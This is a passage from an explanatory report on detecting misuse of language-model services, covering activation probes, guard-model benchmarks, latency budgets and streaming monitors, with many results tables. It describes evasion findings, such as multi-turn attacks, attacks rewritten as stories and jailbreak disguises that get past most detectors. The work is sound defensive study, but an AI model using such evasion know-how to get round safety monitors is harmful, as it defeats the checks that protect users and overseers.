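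To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of the error rates. They gave false positives on ordinary requests a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on harmless security questions 2. Because real attacks are very rare, they wanted the probe almost never to flag an ordinary request, but they could accept an occasional flag on a security question. An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of only 1. With that weight, the probe they eventually selected flagged 0.2% of ordinary short requests instead of 0.7%, but missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%.

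These are the main results, in percent, with the weighted error from the test in the last column:

| Detector | Harmless, short: flagged | Harmless, long: flagged | Short attacks: missed | Long attacks: missed | Multi-turn attacks: missed | Known jailbreaks: missed | Rewritten attacks: missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.2 |
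| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.5 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.2 | 44.8 | 5.4 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.6 |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.0 |

#### Long inputs

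The long test inputs were mostly computer code. Kramár and colleagues surrounded short requests, some harmless and some not, with whole software projects. The inputs with harmless requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The simplest probe gives each token a score and takes the average. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 5, and each harmless token scores −1. With 50 harmless tokens added, the average is 2, which suggests an attack. With 900,000 added, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses the request. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it still missed 87.9% of the long attacks because there were so many other tokens.

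The MultiMax probe replaces the average with a maximum. Let **y**ⱼ be the internal values at token *j* after they have passed through a small neural network. The probe has several heads, and each head *h* has a learned list of weights **v**ₕ. The score is

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (**v**ₕ · **y**ⱼ)

Each head scores every token with its own weights and keeps the highest score, and the probe adds up the scores the heads keep. In the example above, the maximum is 5 however much code surrounds the request. MultiMax missed 0.4% of the long attacks.

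Taking a maximum also causes false alarms, as repeated checks do, because each of 900,000 harmless tokens is another chance for an unusually high score. MultiMax flagged 7.8% of the long harmless inputs, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82.1%.

The selected probe moves a ten-token window along the input, calculates a weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest average. This reduces the influence of a single odd token and prevents distant harmless text from diluting a harmful passage. The probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless inputs. Training an attention probe directly on long inputs gave similar results but cost 22 times as much.

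#### Multi-turn conversations and disguised attacks

Better ways of combining token scores helped less with multi-turn attacks, which begin innocently and become malicious over several messages. The selected probe missed 26.3% of them, about three times its miss rate for short attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5%. The probe also flagged 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Every rate reported for this harmless group is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests it contained only 61 conversations, so the 11.5% figure is imprecise.

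The selected probe missed 2.4% of the attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, which came from published methods, while simple averaging missed 70.5%. Only one detector in the study missed fewer than 1%, and it also flagged 44% of the long harmless inputs.

To create the rewritten attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked each request into a story, and an automatic judge checked that the target model's answer was still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these attacks. Gemini had only one attempt and received no feedback. In an earlier trial, giving it feedback over ten rounds worked no better than repeating the first step ten times.

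Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. They cite arguments from other research that such attacks may be impossible to prevent.

#### The cascade

In the opening example, if the 1,000 attempts resembled the short attacks, the selected probe would flag about 914 of them, along with about 70,000 harmless exchanges. Only 1.3% of its flags would be correct, which is a good reason not to block users based on the probe alone.

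The study therefore combines the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade treats an input as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, treats it as an attack if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to Flash otherwise. At the best setting, it sent about 8% of inputs to Flash, although an appendix gives the share as about 3%. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. It can do better than Flash because the probe is sometimes right about inputs that Flash misjudges.

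The margins of error are wide and most overlap, so the advantage over Flash is uncertain. The test inputs also contained far more attacks and difficult cases than ordinary traffic, so a live system might call Flash more or less often. Kramár and colleagues also note that they studied only inputs, so the results do not show whether a probe could stop a reply halfway through. Their probes use a single layer of the model, and they suspect that some test labels are wrong. Google has nevertheless used the findings to put probes into the public version of Gemini.

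### New attacks and unfamiliar datasets

Most benchmarks lack the deliberate differences that Google DeepMind built into its test. The usual method is to mix several datasets, train on part of the mixture and test on the rest. A probe that Fomin trained and tested this way on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left one whole dataset at a time out of training and tested the probe on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912.

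The probes had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Six datasets contained only attacks and five only harmless prompts, so a probe could classify their prompts correctly from features such as the layout of an email. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Giving some examples more weight, balancing the classes and several other standard remedies did not close the gap. Fomin works at Zenity, a security company, but the result counts against the kind of probe the paper builds. Piet and colleagues' benchmark could allow the same shortcut, because its jailbreaks and harmless prompts come from different collections.

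Guard models can also do much worse on new attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful request as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

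Some of these drops are misleading. The public prompts included about 500 harmless ones, while only 10 of the new prompts were harmless, so a model that lets nearly everything through scores much worse on the new set. Llama Guard 3 8B's score dropped from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it caught only 21.8% of the harmful prompts in the whole test. The different share of harmless prompts cannot explain Qwen3Guard's result, because that model caught 82.0% of all the harmful prompts. The new set is small, and the study's author wrote the prompts expecting them to work.

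### False positives depend on the harmless prompts

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who sell none of the systems they tested, compared 33 systems from 17 developers. They tested specialised detectors and general models such as GPT-5.4, which they asked to judge each prompt. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), which used an earlier version of the benchmark, had found general models far better than the specialised products on the market. In the newer results, the best specialised systems matched the best general models on plain harmful requests and were faster, but the general models did better on jailbreaks.

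Much of the general models' advantage came from harmless requests written in the form of a jailbreak. The median false positive rate on these was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful prompts but flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. However, Waibl and colleagues, like Ferrao and colleagues, label a prompt by what it requests and ignore whether it is written as a jailbreak, so some of these flags would be correct for a detector meant to find jailbreak attempts.

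Newer general models mostly improved by flagging fewer harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of them, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, and both caught about the same share of attacks. One way of disguising text still got past 17 of 19 systems more than half the time. The benchmark did not include real traffic or multi-turn attacks.

Other comparisons used different harmless prompts. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) both present a new detector and measure existing ones alongside it. *Safety Reconstructed* includes a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito. The same guard model can look almost perfect on one set and unusable on another:

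| Guard model | Harmless prompts | Wrongly flagged | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | A general harmless set | 0.1% | *GuardrailAgent* |
| Llama Guard 4 | Prompts with alarming words | 6.8% | *Safety Reconstructed* |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 300 clearly harmless requests | 0.0% | Waibl and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Mostly everyday conversation | 8.8% | Young |
| WildGuard | Mostly everyday conversation | 8.2% | Young |
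| WildGuard | Prompts with alarming words | 23.0% | *Safety Reconstructed* |

The studies also ran the models differently, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference. Even if a detector flags none of 300 harmless requests, its true false positive rate could be as high as 1%. At that rate, the detector in the opening example wrongly flagged almost 100,000 exchanges a day.

A low false positive rate may also mean that a detector rarely flags anything. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while JBShield rejected one and another detector, GradSafe, rejected three. Llama Guard also stopped more attacks than either of the others, and the paper attributes their lower false positive figures to more permissive rules. Buyers often lack the figures to make this comparison. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*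 examined six published defences against prompt injection. Only three reported a usable false positive rate, and each measured it under different conditions.

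## How soon must a verdict arrive?

A service can hold each reply until the monitor's verdict arrives, but this delays harmless users too. The delay budget is the extra waiting time an operator will accept for a check. Where the operator adds this delay determines how much harmful text a user can see before the reply stops.

### Measuring delay

The time to first token is the wait between sending a message and receiving the first token of the reply. *FairBatching* (2025), a paper on scheduling requests to language models, divides it into the time a request spends in a queue and the time the model takes to process the input. The time per token is the average time the model takes to produce each token after the first. Many services state this as a speed, so 20 milliseconds (ms) per token becomes 50 tokens per second.

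The same model can run at different speeds depending on where it is hosted. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied companies that host the same open models. They note that the total time a request takes depends on queues, the network and batching (processing several users' requests together). They recommend publishing delay percentiles up to the 99th, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed.

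An average can hide these slow requests. If 99 checks take 20 ms each and one takes 2 seconds, the average is about 40 ms, but one user has waited fifty times the average. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) describes both the average and the slowest percentiles as important for interactive services. The slowest percentiles matter even more for a monitor that checks each reply many times, because each extra check raises the chance of a slow one, just as it raises the chance of a false positive. With 24 independent checks per reply, about 21% of replies would include at least one check from the slowest 1%.

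### How fast chat services are, and how long users will wait

Good public measurements of the time to first token are scarce. In *Avoiding throttling during peak hours?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user timed five requests to GPT-4.1, an older model. The first token took about 0.7 seconds on average, and the rest followed at 49 tokens per second. With the faster "priority" service, the first token took about 0.5 seconds and the rest followed at 117 tokens per second. Five requests are too few to show how slow the service gets when it is busy.

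Developers' speed targets do not show this either. Microsoft's *Priority processing* page lists targets of more than 100 tokens per second for GPT-5.5 and more than 50 for GPT-5.4, each with "99%" beside it. However, Microsoft calculates speed from the median request in each five-minute period, so almost half the requests in a period could be slower than the target. OpenAI also uses five-minute medians for its speed guarantee, but its *Fast mode FAQ* offers no guarantee for GPT-6 Astra.

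A whole reply takes much longer to arrive than its first token. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a study of medical advice from language models, timed complete calls from a single computer. The calls averaged 9.0 seconds for GPT-5.2, 8.8 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 18.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. If a service did not stream its replies, users would wait about this long to see anything.

Older research on computer interfaces suggests that a delay of 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, a delay of 1 second doesn't interrupt a person's train of thought, and attention drifts after about 10 seconds. People may be more patient with chatbots. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people writing or advice tasks and a chatbot whose first token arrived after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. About a quarter of participants noticed a delay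 at 2 seconds, two thirds at 9 and four fifths at 20. The delay had no significant effect on how many prompts participants sent. They rated the replies as slightly less thoughtful at 2 seconds (5.76 out of 7) than at 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11), and some took the wait as a sign that the model was thinking.

These participants were paid to finish the tasks, so they had a reason to put up with delays that might drive ordinary users to another service. Tan and colleagues also kept the speed constant after the first token, so the experiment did not test pauses in the middle of a reply.

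People seem less patient in spoken conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 31 of 54 participants preferred the virtual character that answered after 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked the one that took 6.5 seconds.

A text service that normally produces its first token after 0.7 seconds could spend about a second on a check and still start replying within 2 seconds, the shortest wait that Tan and colleagues tested. A voice assistant has less time for a check. Sharma and colleagues require that Anthropic's classifiers add no delay before the first token.

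### Five places to put the check

Suppose a model produces its first token after 0.5 seconds and then needs 20 ms for each further token. It writes a reply of 600 tokens, so the last token comes about 12 seconds after the first. Each check takes 0.1 seconds, and a sentence has 25 tokens. These numbers are illustrative. They give the following results for five ways of placing the check:

| Placement | Extra wait for the first text | Extra wait for the end of the reply | Text exposed when the monitor raises a flag |
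|---|---|---|---|
| Check the input before the model starts | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | None |
| Check the input while the model starts | None | None | None, if the verdict comes before the first token |
| Hold the whole reply until the check ends | About 12.1 s | 0.1 s | None |
| Release the reply sentence by sentence | About 0.6 s | 0.1 s | Any earlier sentences that passed |
| Release tokens at once and stop on a flag | None | None | Everything up to the flag, including about 5 tokens written during the check |

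#### Checking the input

Checking the input before the model starts is simple, and the service wastes no computation on requests it blocks. Running the check in parallel with the model hides the delay, because the model needs 0.5 seconds to produce its first token, but it wastes the computation spent on blocked requests. If the check took 0.8 seconds, the service would have to hold the first token for another 0.3 seconds or let about 15 tokens through before the verdict.

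A parallel check has much more time when the model reasons before it replies. Tan and colleagues chose their 20-second delay partly because reasoning models can take that long on difficult inputs. Even a slow guard model could check the input in that time, but running one on every exchange might cost too much.

Neither placement helps with the disguised requests that Cunningham and colleagues could often detect only after the model began to answer. A service that checks only inputs would show the user the whole reply to such a request.

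#### Holding the whole reply

Holding the reply until it is complete lets the monitor read everything the model has written, as in offline annotation. The end of the reply arrives only 0.1 seconds later, but the user has to wait 12 seconds longer to start reading. A 50-token reply, though, would take only about a second to write, so a service could hold short replies without inconveniencing users much.

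An operator could also hold replies only when the input looks suspicious. If this applied to 2% of 600-token replies, the average wait for the first text would rise by only about 0.24 seconds, but the 99th percentile would rise by about 12 seconds because more than 1% of replies would be held until complete. The average would therefore hide the delay for harmless users whose questions often look suspicious, who would regularly wait about 12 seconds.

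#### Releasing one sentence at a time

A sentence buffer holds back the first sentence until the model has finished it and the monitor has checked it. The model takes about 0.5 seconds to write the sentence's 25 tokens, and the check adds 0.1 seconds. The monitor can then check each sentence while the model writes the next.

This works without further pauses as long as a check takes less time than writing a sentence. If *D* is the time for a check, *C* the time to write a sentence and *M* the number of sentences, the end of the reply arrives later by

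extra delay = (*M* − 1) × max(0, *D* − *C*) + *D*

The last *D* appears because the model has nothing left to write during the final check. The 600-token reply has 24 sentences. If each takes 0.5 seconds to write and 0.1 seconds to check, the total extra delay is only 0.1 seconds. If each check took 0.7 seconds, every sentence after the first would add another 0.2 seconds, and the reply would finish 5.3 seconds late. A simpler system that paused the model during every check would add 2.4 seconds even with 0.1-second checks.

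The formula comes from *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a monitor of this kind. The monitor's buffer collects tokens until the next punctuation mark. A guard model with 4 billion parameters then reads the user's message and the reply so far, and the buffer releases the new text only if the verdict is "safe". In the main tests, a verdict of "uncertain" also stopped the reply. Because commas count as boundaries, the "sentences" are often fragments and average only 10 tokens.

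Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying stored replies at simulated speeds. The replies averaged 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and the guard model took an average of 36 ms per check:

| Method | Extra delay at the end of the reply |
|---|---|
| Check once, after the whole reply | 36 ms |
| Pause the model during each of the 16 checks | 576 ms |
| Check while the model writes, at 20 to 160 tokens per second | 36 ms |
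| Check while the model writes, at 320 tokens per second | 102.5 ms |

At 320 tokens per second, the model writes a piece in about 31 ms, so the 36 ms check can no longer keep up.

These figures don't include the wait for the first visible text. At 50 tokens per second, a user would wait about another 0.2 seconds while the model wrote the first piece and the guard model checked it. That delay is still short, but it is several times the reported 36 ms.

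The simulation also uses one average check time and leaves out the queues that can form when many conversations share the guard model. If queues raised the check time to 250 ms, the model that writes 50 tokens per second would finish each 10-token piece 50 ms before the verdict on the previous one. The formula then gives an extra delay of 1 second for the whole reply. An operator would need to know the 99th percentile of the check time under load, which Yu and colleagues do not report.

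On average across five test sets, *SentGuard* flagged 90.5% of unsafe replies within the first two pieces. It also wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe replies at some point, and 15.2% on one test set. These safe replies came from safety benchmarks, so the rate of false flags on ordinary traffic could be lower.

The detection figure counts pieces from the beginning of the reply, so it does not directly measure exposure. A flag on the second piece might come before any harmful text, or just after the buffer has released a harmful first piece. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the buffer does not prevent all exposure, since the service cannot take back text it has already released.

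#### Releasing tokens at once

A monitor that lags 100 ms behind the model exposes about 5 extra tokens at 20 ms per token. At 100 tokens per second, the GPT-5.5 target, the same lag exposes 10. But the monitor may also need to read a good deal of harmful text before it recognises the harm. If *r* is the number of tokens from the start of the harmful passage to the point where the monitor has enough evidence, *L* the lag and *t* the time per token, then

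exposed tokens = *r* + *L* / *t*

In practice, *r* can be much larger than *L* / *t*. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that follows one token behind the model. It stopped about half of harmful replies within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. The average stopping point was 18%, which would be 108 tokens into the 600-token reply. The user would have seen all of those tokens, though some might be harmless introduction. Cutting the lag from 100 ms to 20 ms would stop the reply only 4 tokens sooner, so the operator would gain more from a monitor that recognises harm earlier. How early it does so depends largely on how its builders train it.

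Operators can also choose how much evidence to require before stopping a reply. Li, Sheng and colleagues stop a reply after *k* tokens that the monitor classifies as harmful. As they raised *k*, the share of flags that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful replies caught fell from about 99% to 91%. A higher *k* also lets the user see more of each harmful reply before it stops.

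To keep up, the monitor has to process each token at least as fast as the model writes one. In Li, Sheng and colleagues' timing test, the largest monitor took an average of 1.22 ms to process a token, and a model of the same size took 1.25 ms to write one. This leaves little time for queuing. The test also used short texts of 50 to 100 tokens. A larger chat model would usually write more slowly, which would give the monitor more time.

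Even a short exposure can matter. The pupil's mocking rhyme might have only 40 tokens, which the model would write in 0.8 seconds, and the first 20 could be enough to name the classmate and insult them. A fault in the stopping code can expose far more. The programming error in Sharma and colleagues' system let through up to 128 tokens after a flag, which would take about 2.6 seconds to write at the same speed.

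### Kelp and the cost of checking every token

A service can avoid the lag if it scores each token before releasing it. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a small add-on of 20 million parameters. Like other activation probes, the add-on uses the chat model's internal values, but it also keeps a running summary of the evidence so far and gives each new token a risk score. If the score crosses a threshold, the service can stop the response before showing that token.

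They measured the delay with Qwen3-8B, an open model, on a single Nvidia H20 graphics processor. Each input had 1,000 tokens, and the results are averages over 100 runs:

| Output | Time without Kelp | Time with Kelp | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 132.8 ms | 134.1 ms | 1.3 ms |
| 512 tokens | 11.40 s | 11.70 s | 0.60 ms |
| 1,024 tokens | 22.68 s | 23.10 s | 0.42 ms |

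The paper's claim of less than 0.5 ms per token is based on the longest output. For the 600-token reply, an extra 0.42 to 0.60 ms per token would add 0.25 to 0.36 seconds spread over 12 seconds, which few users would notice.

The figures are less precise than they look. Kelp added 0.31 seconds to the first 512 tokens but only 0.43 seconds to all 1,024, which would mean it added just 0.12 seconds to the second half. Nothing in the design obviously makes it faster on later tokens, so variation between runs may explain part of the difference.

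The test also differed from a live service. It used the standard Transformers software without acceleration tools such as vLLM, and the paper reports no results for batches of requests from different users. The model took about 22 ms per token, so Kelp's 0.42 ms added little to the total. On a server that produced a token every 5 ms, the same 0.42 ms would slow the reply by about 8%.

The paper also gives only averages. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) reports both averages and 99th percentiles for an add-on with a different purpose. On Llama 2 7B, that add-on raised the average time per token from 5.2 to 6.0 ms and the 99th percentile from 6.2 to 7.2 ms. With comparable figures for Kelp under load, an operator could tell how often Kelp would cause a visible pause.

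In another test, Kelp reduced the share of harmful replies from 16.5% to 2.0% when one flagged token was enough to flag the whole reply. But Li, Wu and colleagues replaced each flagged reply entirely with a refusal, even the part before the flag, which a user would already have seen in a live stream. The 2.0% is therefore a good estimate for a service that holds each reply until it is complete, but it understates users' exposure to harmful text when a service shows tokens as they are generated.

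### What a service can do after a flag

The verdict's timing limits what the service can do. If the flag comes before the reply, the service can refuse or pass the request to another model, as Anthropic did when it sent biology questions blocked on Fable 5 to a less capable model. During the reply, it can stop, replace the rest with a refusal, or, as Yu and colleagues suggest, limit the rest to general safety information. After the reply, it can only withdraw what it has shown or send the exchange for review.

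| Response | If the harmful text has not appeared | If the user has seen it | If a harmful tool action has run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Prevents the disclosure | Too late for this text | Too late for this action |
| Stop | Prevents the disclosure | Prevents only further text | Prevents only further actions |
| Withdraw | Unnecessary | Clears the screen, but not copies or memory | Does not undo the action |
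| Hand to another model | Can give a safer answer | Changes only the rest of the reply | Changes only later steps |
| Review later | Lets the disclosure happen | Can help to prevent a repeat | Can help to prevent a repeat |

Withdrawing a reply is the least reliable of these. If a monitor checks the 600-token reply only after all of it has appeared, the opening has already been on the screen for 12 seconds. The user may have copied it, and a program receiving the reply through a developer interface may have saved every token. Withdrawal can still spare someone an offensive passage they have not yet read, but it offers no real protection when the reply contains a private address or the missing step in a dangerous procedure, because a person needs to see such information only once.

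For disclosures of this kind, the service has to reach a verdict before it releases the decisive text, so it can't rely on withdrawing the text or reviewing it later. Stopping a live stream is also risky unless the monitor detects the danger early. An operator could hold the whole reply for the most dangerous topics and use a sentence buffer elsewhere, though any harmful sentence the monitor misses will still get through.

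Tool actions, in which the model uses other software to send an email or delete a file, also need a verdict beforehand, but the delay is easier to accept. The software normally needs the complete instruction before it can act, so holding the instruction for a check doesn't keep the user from text they could already be reading. If each check took 0.1 seconds, a task with ten such actions would take one second longer. Yu and colleagues, whose monitor handles only text, recommend adding permission checks for tools and passing high-risk cases to a person. A person could take minutes to decide, so human review is practical only for actions that can wait.

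## How can a monitor judge a reply that is still being written?

How early a monitor detects harm depends largely on its training labels. These labels usually describe finished exchanges, but the monitor has to judge a reply after ten, fifty and two hundred tokens.

### Why a harmless opening can score 0.5

Suppose two pupils send the homework assistant the same message, which uses the rude-character trick to ask for a rhyme about a classmate. Both replies begin "Here is a rhyme about Tom, who sits by the window." The model picks tokens partly at random, so one reply goes on to mock Tom and the other praises his drawings. Annotators label the first exchange harmful and the second harmless.

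The simplest way to train a monitor is to give every token in an exchange that exchange's label. At each token, the monitor estimates the probability *q* that the exchange is harmful. The loss at that token, called cross-entropy, is −log *q* if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − *q*) if it is harmless. Training adjusts the monitor to reduce the total loss.

The two exchanges are identical as far as the word "window", so the monitor has to give both the same score up to that point. If a share *s* of the training exchanges with this opening are harmful, the average loss for the opening is

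−*s* log *q* − (1 − *s*) log(1 − *q*)

This is smallest when *q* = *s*. With one harmful and one harmless exchange, *s* is 0.5, so training pushes the opening's score towards 0.5, as Cunningham and colleagues explain, even though the opening contains nothing harmful.

A score of 0.5 correctly predicts how the training exchanges end, but it is too high for a live monitor because harmful exchanges are much rarer in real traffic than in training data. It also leaves little room for error, since a slight overestimate would stop a harmless reply in its first line if the operator stops replies that score above 0.6.

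Another shortcut is to train a classifier on complete replies and then run it on each partial reply as if it were complete. Li, Sheng and colleagues tested this with classifiers built on three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over harmful and harmless replies and multiplied by 100. The last column shows their own Streaming Content Monitor, which they trained for partial replies:

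| Model size (parameters) | Whole-reply classifier, complete replies | Same classifier, growing replies | Streaming Content Monitor, growing replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The largest whole-reply classifier wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless replies when it was run on the complete text, but 36.8% when it was run on them as they were being written. It had been trained only on finished text, and each partial reply gave it another chance to make a mistake.

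### Labels for each token

The most direct solution is to give each token its own label, so that Tom's seat by the window counts as harmless in both replies. People find it hard to label single tokens consistently, and *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) mentions low agreement between annotators. Both monitors described here therefore use software-generated token labels.

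#### Streaming Content Monitor

Li, Sheng and colleagues first tried two ways of finding the harmful words in a reply. One compared each word's likelihood under a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it. The other asked a strong language model to pick out the harmful words. They checked the results by hand and found neither method good enough.

The word labels come from a rule based on grammar. A language model first labels each sentence as harmful or harmless. In a harmful sentence, the nouns, verbs and adjectives count as harmful words, and the rest count as harmless. If a mocking rhyme contains the line "Tom smells like old cheese", the harmful words are "Tom", "smells", "old" and "cheese". None of these is harmful by itself. They get the label from the sentence, and the rule leaves out only grammatical words such as "like".

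The rule also requires the sentence labels to agree with the label for the whole reply, so a harmful reply must contain at least one harmful sentence and a harmless reply must contain none. Li, Sheng and colleagues started with 14,064 harmful and 29,564 harmless replies and ended with 12,837 and 16,245. If the agreement rule explains this drop, it removed 45% of the harmless replies, including those with a sentence that the labelling model marked as harmful. A live monitor would have particular trouble with such replies, but they are missing from both the training data and the test. The largest version of the monitor had a false positive rate of 2.3% on the test, and the rate may therefore be higher in live use.

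During training, a second scorer judges the whole reply from its last token. An extra loss term connects its verdict with the token scores. If *h* is the probability that the whole reply is harmful and *m* is the highest score of any token, the term is

−log(1 − *h* + *hm*)

With *h* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.2, this gives a loss of 1.27. If *m* rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09. The term raises at least one token's score when the whole reply looks harmful, and has almost no effect when *h* is close to zero. Without this term, the monitor missed more harmful replies. The builders remove the second scorer before deploying the monitor, because a live monitor never has the last token in time.

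#### Qwen3Guard-Stream

Zhao and colleagues built Qwen3Guard-Stream, a version of the Qwen3Guard guard model that judges each token as it arrives. Their labels mark the point where a reply becomes unsafe. To find it, they cut off an unsafe reply after each token and had several language models continue it. The ordinary Qwen3Guard then judged each completed version as safe, unsafe or "controversial", a category for content that some policies allow and others forbid. A token counted as unsafe in this test if at least 85% of the versions were unsafe or controversial. In trials, this threshold matched human judgements well.

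On its own, the test would often mark the harm too early, because some models readily write harmful text from a harmless opening. So a larger model, Qwen3-235B, also read the text up to each suspicious token and judged only what was already there. The first token that both checks marked as unsafe became the boundary. Tokens before it counted as safe, and tokens after it received the reply's original label. In the reply that mocks Tom, the boundary should fall within the first mocking line.

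In use, Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a reply only after two unsafe tokens in a row. The Streaming Content Monitor instead counts harmful tokens anywhere in the reply until it reaches a limit, so wrongly marked tokens add up in long replies. Suppose a monitor wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless tokens, independently of each other. In a harmless 600-token reply, it would mark three on average, and a limit of three would stop about 58% of such replies. Requiring two marked tokens in a row would flag only about 1.5% of them. Real mistakes tend to cluster around the same passage, so the advantage of requiring two in a row would be smaller in practice.

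Qwen3Guard-Stream is slightly less accurate than the ordinary version because it can't use the rest of the reply. On seven English test sets of replies, the average F1 fell from 83.9 to 81.1 for the largest model and from 83.7 to 81.8 for the middle-sized one. But Qwen3Guard-Stream processes each token only once, while the ordinary version would have to reprocess the whole reply at every check.

When a monitor flags a specific token, the service can also go back to a point before the harm. Zhao and colleagues combined the monitor with CARE, a system that holds back 40 tokens, rolls back after a flag and has the model try again up to five times. On a test of mostly harmful prompts, the share of safe replies from Qwen3-4B rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by a larger Qwen model. Users would have waited an average of 70 extra tokens, about 1.4 seconds at 20 ms per token.

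### Forecasting where the reply is going

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) presents StreamGuard, a monitor that estimates how harmful the finished reply is likely to be, given the user's message and the reply so far. StreamGuard doesn't need to locate the point where a reply turns harmful, so it can raise a flag before any harmful text appears.

To create the training targets, they have four open models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5, each continue a partial reply four times. Qwen3Guard-8B scores each of the 16 completed replies from 0 to 1, and the average is the target. If 12 of the 16 continuations mocked Tom and scored 1, and the other four scored 0, the target for the opening would be 0.75. Only the last token of the original reply receives the ordinary label.

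This target resembles the 0.5 from ordinary training, since both average over the ways a reply might end. But the dataset may contain only one ending for a given opening, and if that ending is harmful, ordinary training treats the opening as harmful too. Sixteen continuations show whether the opening usually leads to harm.

A service that acts on forecasts will also stop some replies that would have turned out fine. Even if a forecast of a 0.75 chance of harm is exactly right, a service that stops every reply with that forecast will be wrong a quarter of the time. Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm. It might be acceptable when the service is trying to block instructions for a weapon, but probably not when it is trying to block a rhyme.

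StreamGuard's targets also depend on which models wrote the continuations. The earlier comparison of seven models showed how differently they can answer the same prompts, so the targets are only suitable if the chat model behaves roughly like the four that wrote the continuations. If it refuses more often than they do, the forecasts will be too high.

### On time, late or missed

Zhao and colleagues created a test that measures when a monitor first flags a reply. Human annotators marked the sentence in which each reply first became unsafe or controversial, and the researchers kept the 813 replies on which annotators agreed. In nearly 86% of these, the monitor Qwen3Guard-Stream raised its first flag within the marked sentence. They also collected 569 replies that included the model's reasoning, which is less structured and harder to judge. The monitor detected unsafe content within the first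 128 tokens in about 67% of these.

Kavumba and colleagues used the same 813 replies but defined success differently. They count a flag as on time if it comes by the end of the marked sentence, late if it comes afterwards, and missed if the monitor never flags the reply. They chose the end of the sentence as the cutoff because an unsafe sentence often begins with neutral words, and the annotations do not show where in the sentence the harm starts.

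The table compares Qwen3Guard-Stream with several versions of StreamGuard, all with 8 billion parameters. "Strict" means that the monitor treats controversial content as unsafe. The last column uses a separate set of harmless replies that share many words with unsafe requests. All figures are percentages except F1, which is multiplied by 100:

| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed | F1 | Harmless replies flagged |
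|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B-strict | 89.9 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 95.9 | 4.6 |
| StreamGuard, average of the continuations | 92.6 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 97.5 | 4.5 |
| StreamGuard, most harmful continuation | 95.1 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 98.1 | 6.8 |
| StreamGuard, least harmful continuation | 82.5 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 95.5 | 4.1 |
| StreamGuard, continuations from Llama 3 8B only | 93.8 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 97.6 | 5.2 |
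| StreamGuard, continuations from Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 95.9 | 4.4 |

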